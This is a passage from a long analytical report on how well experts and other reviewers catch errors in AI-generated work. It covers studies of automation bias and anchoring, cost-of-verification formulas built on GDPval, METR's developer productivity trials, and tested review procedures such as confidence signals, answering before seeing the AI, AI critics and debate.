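odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | infection) / P(evidence | no infection).

Suppose a test is positive for 90 per cent of patients with an infection and for 40 per cent of those without one. If a patient has a 50 per cent chance of infection before the test, a positive result raises it to 69 per cent and a negative result lowers it to 14 per cent, so the negative result is much more informative. The Danish physicians who used the AI ignored such differences.

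The physicians also counted the same evidence twice, treating a second signal as separate confirmation of the AI's prediction even when it added no new information. In the example above, counting one positive result twice would raise the probability of infection to about 84 per cent instead of 69. Such errors led the physicians to prescribe more antibiotics. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists likewise gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

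These results are compatible with those of the trial in Pakistan because the two experiments measured different things. The Danish physicians' scepticism lowers the influence of all the AI's advice, good and bad. The trial measured how much harm bad advice does to physicians who use it. Someone can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. The Danish physicians' scepticism lowers both a and b, as defined earlier, but reviewers need to lower b without losing much of a.

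The AI label made the Danish physicians less willing to follow a prediction but made the Greek teachers more willing to accept a harsh grade. The physicians were comparing the AI with dipsticks, which they had probably used for years, while the teachers were comparing it with an unknown colleague. The label's effect therefore seems to depend on the task and on what reviewers would otherwise rely on.

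### Speed

These experiments recorded whether participants were right, not how long they took to notice that the AI was wrong, so they don't test the popular claim that experts find an AI's errors faster than non-experts do. Xu and colleagues used decision time only to adjust their statistics. None of the experiments covered code review or translation, where it would be fairly easy to plant a bug or a mistranslation and record when a reviewer marks it.

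Two other sources report times, but neither compares experts with novices. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model took an average of 519 seconds per case and those without it 565 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. These times cover the whole diagnosis, not just the search for errors. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) mentions a study in which people identified errors 41 per cent more slowly in work that used AI.

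A test of speed would also have to count the errors people never find. Suppose an expert finds six of ten planted errors, taking an average of four minutes each, while a novice finds only the two most obvious ones, taking one minute each. By average time, the novice looks four times as fast. A fairer test would compare the share of all the errors each has found after one minute, five minutes and so on. The novice might match the expert at first and then fall behind.

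Without such a test, it is quite possible that experts find some errors almost at once, as Torrey did, and others only after hours, as Schwartz did.

### The value of a first judgement

Whether reviewers have their own answer before seeing the AI's helps explain several of these results. A reviewer who has already written down an answer will notice when the AI's is different. Someone who sees the AI's answer first has only a vague sense of whether it looks right, so a plausible error raises no doubt.

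How useful the disagreement is depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose an AI is right in 90 per cent of cases and a reviewer in 80 per cent, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never make the same mistake. They disagree whenever either of them is wrong and the other right, or when both are wrong in different ways. The probability of disagreement is then

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

The AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, all of which produce a disagreement. Disagreements occur in 28 per cent of cases, so the AI is wrong in 0.10/0.28, or about 36 per cent, of them, and each is well worth checking again. For a reviewer who is right only 11.5 per cent of the time, like the physicians judging skin disease, the same calculation gives 11 per cent. Disagreement then barely raises the chance that the AI is wrong, which is 10 per cent across all cases.

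Reviewers and models sometimes make the same mistake, as with the stew in the earlier experiment. In those cases, the reviewer's own first answer doesn't help catch the error.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half to see the AI's first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first. This measure of deference is poor for comparing physicians with students, but it is fairer here because the two randomly assigned groups should have known about equally much. Overall final accuracy was about the same in either order. When the AI is usually right, as it was in this experiment, deferring to it hurts accuracy in a few cases and helps in many others.

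A related problem is anchoring, in which people start from a number or answer they have been given and don't move far enough away from it. Goulas and colleagues report that the Greek teachers anchored strongly on the suggested 5 for both good and bad work, whether it came from a colleague or an AI. Strictness or generosity alone would have shifted the grades for good and bad work in the same direction. The researchers didn't ask any teachers to grade the same exercise without a suggestion, so the exact size of the effect is unknown. But anyone who reviews a draft starts from somebody else's answer, so anchoring would be a problem even if people treated AI exactly as they treat a colleague.

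### Fluent text and unfamiliar subjects

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before computers could write fluent prose. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that fluent text makes this bias more likely, and NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this effect as plausible but reports that none of the studies it found had tested the effect directly.

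The experiment with moles comes close to such a test. The AI's verdicts were equally accurate in every group. Wrong verdicts lowered lay people's scores by 21.1 points when they came with a written explanation and by 14.6 points when they did not, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Lay people also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In Columbia DBMI's account of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that for less experienced users the explanation may itself become "part of the evidence that convinces them".

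There is no comparable evidence for experts. Among the physicians, written explanations didn't noticeably increase the harm from wrong advice, and they brought confidence more closely into line with accuracy. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether fluency misleads experts, because all its flawed advice was fluent. Researchers would have to give experts the same errors in both polished and clumsy wording.

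Fluency probably influences reviewers most when they have no other way to judge the content, as when King accepted a chatbot's advice about flour. A reviewer may also be able to judge some parts of a document but not others. A pharmacist reviewing a report would probably see at once that combining simvastatin with clarithromycin is dangerous, but might not notice that the survival statistics are wrong or that one of the references doesn't exist. The scientists who reviewed answers about their own papers had much the same problem with the citations. An expert's approval of a whole document is therefore less reliable for the parts they can't judge.

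Experts also need to stay attentive when errors are rare. In the experiments with skin disease, mammograms and ChatGPT's diagnoses, the AI was wrong in at least one case in six. Stein warned that experts check less as a system proves reliable. Dratsch and colleagues used only ten correct suggestions to establish trust, but a system in daily use might give hundreds of good answers before its first serious mistake. So these experiments may well overestimate how often experts would catch such a mistake.

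## The time and cost of checking

A reviewer who catches every error may still take so long that using the AI isn't worthwhile. Mollick's rule for deciding this requires figures for working time, checking time and the chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated all three for the GDPval tasks.

### From 90 times as fast to 1.12 times

For a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task after a bad result, their formula has the same form as Mollick's:

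T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the professional would need alone and w is the win rate, which here counts only outright wins. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39 per cent of its comparisons, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes.

A professional who uses GPT-5 this way is 1.12 times as fast as one who works alone (404/360). If nobody reviewed or redid anything, the factor would be about 90 (404/4.5). Review and rework also reduce the cost saving, from a factor of 474 to 1.18.

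The model saves time when T is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R)/H = 113.5/404 ≈ 0.28.

GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, so using it would have slowed professionals to 0.87 times their normal speed. o4-mini won 29.1 per cent and would have left their speed about the same.

Review takes up 96 per cent of the time spent on an attempt with GPT-5, so a faster model would save little time. Halving the review time would raise the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.32. Raising the win rate from 39 to 52 per cent would have the same effect. Even a model that won every comparison would make professionals only 3.6 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece.

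A professional could also ask the model again after a bad result. With up to n attempts before the professional takes over, the expected time is

Tₙ = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ]/w + (1 − w)ⁿH.

Two attempts with GPT-5 give a speed-up of 1.21, and unlimited attempts give 1.39. Each extra attempt takes M + R and saves wH on average, so another attempt saves time if wH is greater than M + R, the same condition as for the first. GPT-4o fails that condition, and unlimited attempts with it slow the professional to 0.46 times normal speed.

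Patwardhan and colleagues think this formula understates how useful the models are, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and review the next version faster. But it may also overstate their usefulness, because it gives every task the same chance of success. If GPT-5 won 78 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, its average would still be 39 per cent, but someone who kept asking for a good version of a task from the second half would never finish.

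The inputs are also rough. Professionals estimated H from memory, though other specialists checked their estimates. R is the time graders took to rank pieces of work, and someone who has to sign a document may check it more slowly. The calculation assumes that the professional's own work needs no review. If someone spent 109 minutes reviewing that work too, the speed-up would be 1.20.

### How much work needs redoing

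Under the formula, the professional redoes everything that didn't win, including ties and work that was slightly weaker but usable. As explained earlier, at most about 18 per cent of GPT-5's work both lost and was unfit for use. If the professional redid only that part, the expected time would fall to about 186 minutes and the speed-up would be 2.2. The standard a firm sets for acceptable work therefore affects the expected time more here than halving the review time does.

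Whether ties count also matters when comparing models. The 84.9 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 includes ties. Putting that figure into the formula with GPT-5's times gives a speed-up of 2.3, but part of the apparent improvement over GPT-5's 1.12 comes from counting ties as successes. A firm that is satisfied with work as good as its own employees' should count ties, as long as it does so for both models.

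A firm's own tasks may also be harder for models than GDPval's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An employer can't safely take w from a published table.

### When missed errors look like savings

Like Mollick's rule, this formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. The experiments on expert review make that hard to believe, but the formula is easy to extend. Let d be the detection rate, here the share of failed pieces that the reviewer catches and redoes. The expected time becomes

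T = M + R + d(1 − w)H.

With d = 0.8, the expected time for GPT-5 falls from 360 to 311 minutes and the speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.30. The reviewer who misses a fifth of the failures looks more productive because each miss saves a day's work. But about 12 per cent of all the model's outputs (0.2 × 0.61) are now failures that the reviewer approves, and these make up nearly a quarter of approved outputs. Many are merely weaker than a professional's work, since a "failure" here still means any output that did not beat the professional's.

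Wrongly rejecting good work adds time instead of saving it. If the reviewer also rejected a tenth of GPT-5's winning pieces, the average task would take about 16 minutes longer. A manager who measures only time will therefore favour reviewers who approve too much over those who reject too much.

To correct this, the calculation needs the cost of a missed failure. Call it L and express it in minutes of the professional's time, so that a refund or a lost client counts as the working time it would pay for. The expected total is then

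M + R + d(1 − w)H + (1 − d)(1 − w)L.

With d = 0.8, this comes to 311 + 0.122L minutes for GPT-5. It exceeds the 404 minutes of working alone once L is more than about 765 minutes, or 13 hours. If the average missed failure wastes 100 hours, missed failures add 732 minutes per task, more than twice as much as everything else combined.

The same reasoning shows when review is worth its cost. Review takes R minutes and, for each failure it catches, replaces a loss of L with H minutes of work. It pays if

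d(1 − w)(L − H) > R.

The table applies both conditions to GPT-5 and to a hypothetical model that has the same working times and detection rate but fails only 15 per cent of the time. Each amount is the average cost of a missed failure, measured in hours of the professional's time.

| Share of work that fails | Cheapest to use it unchecked | Cheapest to use it and review | Cheapest to work alone |
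|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | under 10 hours | 10 to 13 hours | over 13 hours |
| 15% | under 22 hours | 22 to 134 hours | over 134 hours |

For GPT-5, review is the best choice only when the cost of an error falls within a narrow range. Below that range, errors cost too little to justify 109 minutes of checking, and above it, the errors that reviewers miss cost too much. The better model makes review worthwhile over a much wider range, but an error must cause twice the loss before checking is justified. These thresholds assume that professionals working alone make no costly mistakes, which makes working alone look better than it is. They also assume that reviewers stay equally alert when failures become rare, which overstates the benefit of review.

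L can be very large. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited papers that do not exist and misattributed a legal quotation (Fahn and Li). The report had cost A$440,000, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025). A tenth of that would pay for several hundred hours of work at the wages used in GDPval, far more time than it would have taken to check whether the papers existed.

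### The person who checks may not bear the loss

An employee who decides whether to check a report usually loses much less from a mistake than the employer or the client does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference mathematically. In the model, a worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the output, and each extra unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. The best choice for the worker is always one of the three in the table (unchecked use, checked use or working alone), and a small change in the worker's skill can change which one is best.

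In this model, a more capable AI can lower the quality of the work an institution receives. A worker who is poor at checking may do the task alone when the AI is weak, but rationally use a better AI without checking its output. This can happen even if the worker is not careless and does not misplace trust in the AI.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi illustrate their method with one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, which got 14 right by itself. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, so a hospital that recorded only time would have counted this as a clear success. From the accuracy figures, the researchers infer that the clinician detected about 9 per cent of the AI's wrong readings. That inference assumes the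 clinician started from the AI's answer every time, and the two-case difference between working alone and with the AI could easily be chance.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy. It predicts that the cost of automating a task will fall much faster than the cost of verifying the result, because verification depends on scarce experts and sometimes on slow feedback. The gap would create pressure to use AI without verifying its work. The GDPval figures already fit the premise about costs, since GPT-5's work cost about 76 cents per task and the review cost $86.

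### The verification burden

Review time often varies, though these calculations treat it as fixed. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). She calls the work of checking AI output the "verification burden" and divides it into mental effort, time and motivation. Writers usually know when they have finished, but reviewers don't know whether an error exists, so they don't know when to stop looking. Finding an error starts another round of correction and checking, which the GDPval formula leaves out. A careful check that finds nothing can also feel like wasted work.

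Feigh also cites research which found that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. A reviewer may therefore notice a failure and still let it through, which lowers d as much as overlooking it would.

Press coverage has overstated Feigh's argument. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, presents it under the headline claim that errors are erasing any productivity gains. Feigh mentions real gains in office work and writes that the studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". The best-known contrary evidence she cites is a trial of programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

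### Programmers who were slower than they thought

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took, including changes after a colleague's review, and the researchers checked some of these times against screen recordings.

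The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

Feigh writes that completion times rose when the trial included a verification step, but the trial only compared tasks with and without AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and the recordings show that they spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Removing those 11 minutes would still leave 108, so checking explains only a little over half of the slowdown. The developers also spent time writing requests, waiting for answers and doing nothing visible on the screen.

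Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the researchers expected better results on new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools also date from early 2025.

In August 2025, METR started a larger experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by an estimated 18 per cent for the original developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain and compatible with a slowdown of 9 per cent. METR considers them unreliable mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take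 him 20.

The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. The re-analysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this, estimating a speed-up of 6 per cent across all tasks but 12 per cent on those where developers had predicted a large benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much. The earlier result of a 19 per cent slowdown is no longer a good guide to current tools.

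METR has since tried to avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot didn't include people working without AI, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves. The task is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the script and time it.

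### Time saved by one person and spent by another

Even accurate times for individual tasks can miss review work that falls to colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this work in 718 firms' records of when employees submitted code, reviewed it and completed projects. They compared changes over time at firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those at firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks semi-independently, employees wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more code changes for review.

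The number of completed work items rose little, if at all, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, attracted more comments and led to revisions more often. These results are the strongest evidence that checking limits the gains from AI in practice, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. They are limited, though, because firms chose when to adopt the tools and a completed item may be better or worse than before. Longer reviews may also reflect a queue of waiting changes, not only more errors in each change.

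Surveys suggest that something similar happens with reports and slides. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab asked 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40 per cent said they had received some in the past month, and 53 per cent admitted to sending it at least sometimes. Recipients estimated that they spent one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

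Most of that cost does not come from AI. Jacobs quotes Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, as saying that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than colleagues would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If the $9 million covers the full two hours, the part due to AI is about $1.5 million. The survey's figures also leave out the time the senders saved, so the company might have gained or lost overall.

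A survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, has the same gap. Its respondents spend more than half a working day each week fixing AI output, yet 92 per cent say AI makes them more productive, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026). Both can be true if AI saves them more time than they spend fixing its output. But the survey doesn't measure the time saved, and METR's trial showed how badly people can judge it.

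METR's survey shows that the answer also depends on what is asked. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on the wording. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive display of their data. Without AI, nobody would have spent the hours it "saved" on these tasks. METR thinks even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

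These surveys leave out errors that respondents never noticed. Lockey and Gillespie found that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure doesn't show how often they do so. An employee who checks nothing reports no time spent on checking, and someone else has to deal with any errors.

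## Review procedures that have been tested

Reviewers miss many errors when they read an AI's work and decide whether it looks right, even if they have had 20 hours of training in using AI. Researchers have therefore tried changing what reviewers see, when they see it and which cases they look at. Some errors can also be checked for in ways that hardly depend on the reviewer's judgement.

### Warning signals

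The physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice from ChatGPT had no indication of which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which some physicians had one. The 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and, as in the first trial, three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a traffic-light signal for each case.

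According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three models are completely confident. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90 per cent and the ratings are 95, 90 and 70, the average is 85 and the light is red.

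Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the recommendation was sound, the gain on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 15 points. In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered the average score by 14 points, so the cues, with their overall gain of 7.6 points, may undo about half the harm. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and only the earlier one had a group that received sound advice throughout.

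Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. When a researcher alters ChatGPT's recommendation, the result differs from what the rating models would have advised, so they have a good chance of detecting the error. But when GPT-5.1 makes a real error, models from other companies may be prone to the same error and so less likely to detect it.

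A green light could make clinicians' diagnoses worse. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, describes one in which clinicians diagnosed better when they could see how certain the AI was, but did worse when the AI showed high certainty. The trial's designers kept a standard warning beside the green light for this reason.

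An AI can also signal doubt by declining to give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7 to 41.4 per cent among experts whose AI advised them every time, and rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent among those whose AI had sometimes abstained. The AI's recommendations were always appropriate in the tasks used to measure acceptance, so the experiment shows that abstention can keep experts from ignoring good advice, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice.

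### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can write down their own answer before looking at the AI's, to reduce anchoring. Whether this improves the final result seems to depend on how often the AI is wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this procedure on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half the recommendations were misleading, and the other half matched an expert panel's answer. In one scenario with a misleading recommendation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The recommendation was to call on pupils at random, because the pupil's silence supposedly showed a lack of engagement.

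When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right, compared with trainees who saw it first. Their odds of copying it completely were 0.4 times as high. When the recommendation was right, trainees who answered first had 0.82 times the odds of a correct answer. That difference could be due to chance (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but a small loss is plausible because people may be slow to give up an answer they have committed to.

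An example shows how these two effects balance. Suppose reviewers who see the AI's answer first are right in 50 per cent of cases when it is wrong and in 80 per cent when it is right. Applying Yan's odds ratios, answering first would raise the first figure to about 66 per cent and lower the second to about 77. With an AI that is wrong in a share e of cases, the change in accuracy is

15.7e − 3.3(1 − e)

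percentage points, which is positive when e is above about 18 per cent. The starting figures are invented and the loss is uncertain, so the threshold is only a rough guide. But it helps to explain why Xu and colleagues, whose AI was wrong in 17 to 21 per cent of cases, found about the same overall accuracy in either order. If following a wrong answer costs much more than rejecting a right one, answering first is worthwhile at lower error rates too.

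*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found a slight advantage for the opposite order. The study gave 70 US physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own assessment with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85 per cent and those who answered before consulting it scored 82, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did better by about nine points, which is less likely to be chance. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, and physicians without it scored 75. Deferring to the AI did little harm in this study because it was so accurate and no errors had been planted.

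In the same trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it seems, from the transcripts, to have been influenced by them anyway. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the model only the case and compare the two answers afterwards.

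A reviewer can also assess the AI's judgements one at a time. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts first rated teaching videos unaided, then saw an AI's ratings and recorded how far they agreed with each. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings. In the earlier notation, they accepted a = 0.90 of the right advice and b = 0.56 of the wrong advice, so a − b = 0.34. They caught more of the errors in which the AI reported something falsely (51 per cent) than of those in which it missed something (40 per cent).

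The experts missed more than half the errors, but the errors did little damage to their own ratings. They changed only 21 per cent of their ratings after seeing a planted error, and only 17 per cent of those changes went in the wrong direction. The errors therefore misled them in about 4 per cent of cases (0.21 × 0.17). When the AI was right, they changed their ratings only 17 per cent of the time, so they also gained little from its good advice. A procedure that asks for the expert's own answer first makes the expert less likely to change it, whether the AI is right or wrong. The expert may still miss errors in the AI's version, which matters if the client receives that version.

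Physicians in the skin disease experiment did well with a prediction and no explanation. Zewe's account of that study suggests a compromise in which clinicians first give a hypothesis and the AI then proposes other conditions to consider. This would widen the search and leave clinicians less exposed to a persuasive argument for one answer.

### Having an AI look for errors

In an early field experiment with research staff at the consulting firm Accenture, a tool highlighted possible errors and omissions in text from a language model. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that this made the staff's work more accurate without significantly increasing the time they took.

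A critique also explains what might be wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early result, from 2022, in which people who read a summary with a language model's critique found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who read the summary alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that such tasks were simple compared with work in which only a specialist can recognise the flaw.

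Recent models can find many flaws in specialist work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so adding a second system from a different developer may help more than running the first one again. The seven errors that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

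In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One scientist called an AI's first point a major issue that none of the human reviewers had raised. Another found the AI reviews "very good at judging the technical matters" but thought some points in the human reviews could come only from years of experience. Comments like these show that AI reviewers can add something to expert review, but not how often they do.

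Litvak didn't count false alarms, but a critic's value depends on them as much as on the errors it catches. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics can invent problems. Suppose a report makes 200 statements, ten of them wrong, and a critic flags 71 per cent of the wrong statements and 5 per cent of the right ones. It will flag about seven wrong statements and nine or ten right ones. The reviewer then has about 17 statements to check closely instead of 200, but must still be able to tell which of the 17 are wrong. About three errors remain among the statements the critic didn't flag, which the reviewer may now read less carefully.

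Adding a human reviewer may not improve on an AI critic's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

Some researchers have AI systems argue both sides so that the reviewer also sees the case against an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 192 people on questions outside their knowledge. Everyone could question GPT-4, which was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. The arguments improved accuracy on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including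 the wrong ones. Online research is therefore a poor safeguard when reviewers look mainly for confirmation.

Debate did better in other experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so it was a weak baseline. At work, the alternative to a debate is usually to accept the answer of a model that is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues made that comparison and found no overall gain.

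*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that took specialist knowledge to judge. Debate helped the human judges, but the results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though the fall could be due to chance. An organisation that replaces the human judge with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will still help.

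Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who questioned a model did better than people alone or the model alone. They conclude that these people probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't. Experts have more knowledge of that kind than lay people do, which is a reason to expect critiques and debates to work better for them. Their conclusion also suggests that the benefit will shrink as models learn more of what experts know.

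### Giving each case to a person or to an AI

In all these procedures, a person and an AI work on the same case. Agarwal and colleagues found that in radiology it is usually better to give each case to one or the other.

One study had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve it. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

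The average hides two opposite effects. When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, its prediction made the radiologists more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, its prediction made them less accurate. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would never lose accuracy on average by seeing more of it, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the error with a formula:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds without the AI).

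The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's prediction if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. A radiologist who used the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and would calculate the ratio from what the AI adds to their own reading. The estimates for the real radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. They also calculated the ratio as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

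Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help but can't by itself make a radiologist worse, whereas the second mistake, treating its prediction as separate evidence, can. Suppose 15 per cent of patients have a disease, and the AI puts this patient's probability at 30 per cent. That would raise the suspicion of someone who knew nothing else, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But suppose a radiologist has already seen the shadow on the X-ray and put the probability at 50 per cent. The AI has examined the same shadow and given a lower probability, so its prediction should probably lower the radiologist's estimate. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence instead raises the estimate to about 56 per cent, using the weights above. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this mistake would push the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings.

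This is why they assign most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. When the AI is confident that a disease is absent, a radiologist who sees its prediction does better than one who doesn't, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, a radiologist does better without its prediction. Seeing the prediction also made readings about 4 per cent slower.

The share of cases that should go to a radiologist depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this share for airspace opacity, a kind of shadowing in the lungs, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about 51 per cent of cases and should decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

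The result depends on mistakes by the radiologists that training might correct. In the same calculation, people who combined the evidence correctly would work together with the AI in many more cases. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for generative AI. Their AI supplied only a probability, whereas a language model's report contains reasons and sources that a reviewer can check separately.

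Jain and colleagues tested a similar division of labour on a task that involves language models directly, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were true. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and they took the share of judgements that agreed as its confidence. It was right about 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences. Groups of paid online raters, who were not specialists, were right about 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5. Giving people just those sentences changed overall accuracy by

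(280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6

percentage points, from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, while people checked only 15 per cent of the sentences.

Splitting cases by confidence puts reviewers' time where it is most useful, but it misses errors that the AI makes confidently. Based on the same figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of these, over half, would not have been reviewed by a person.

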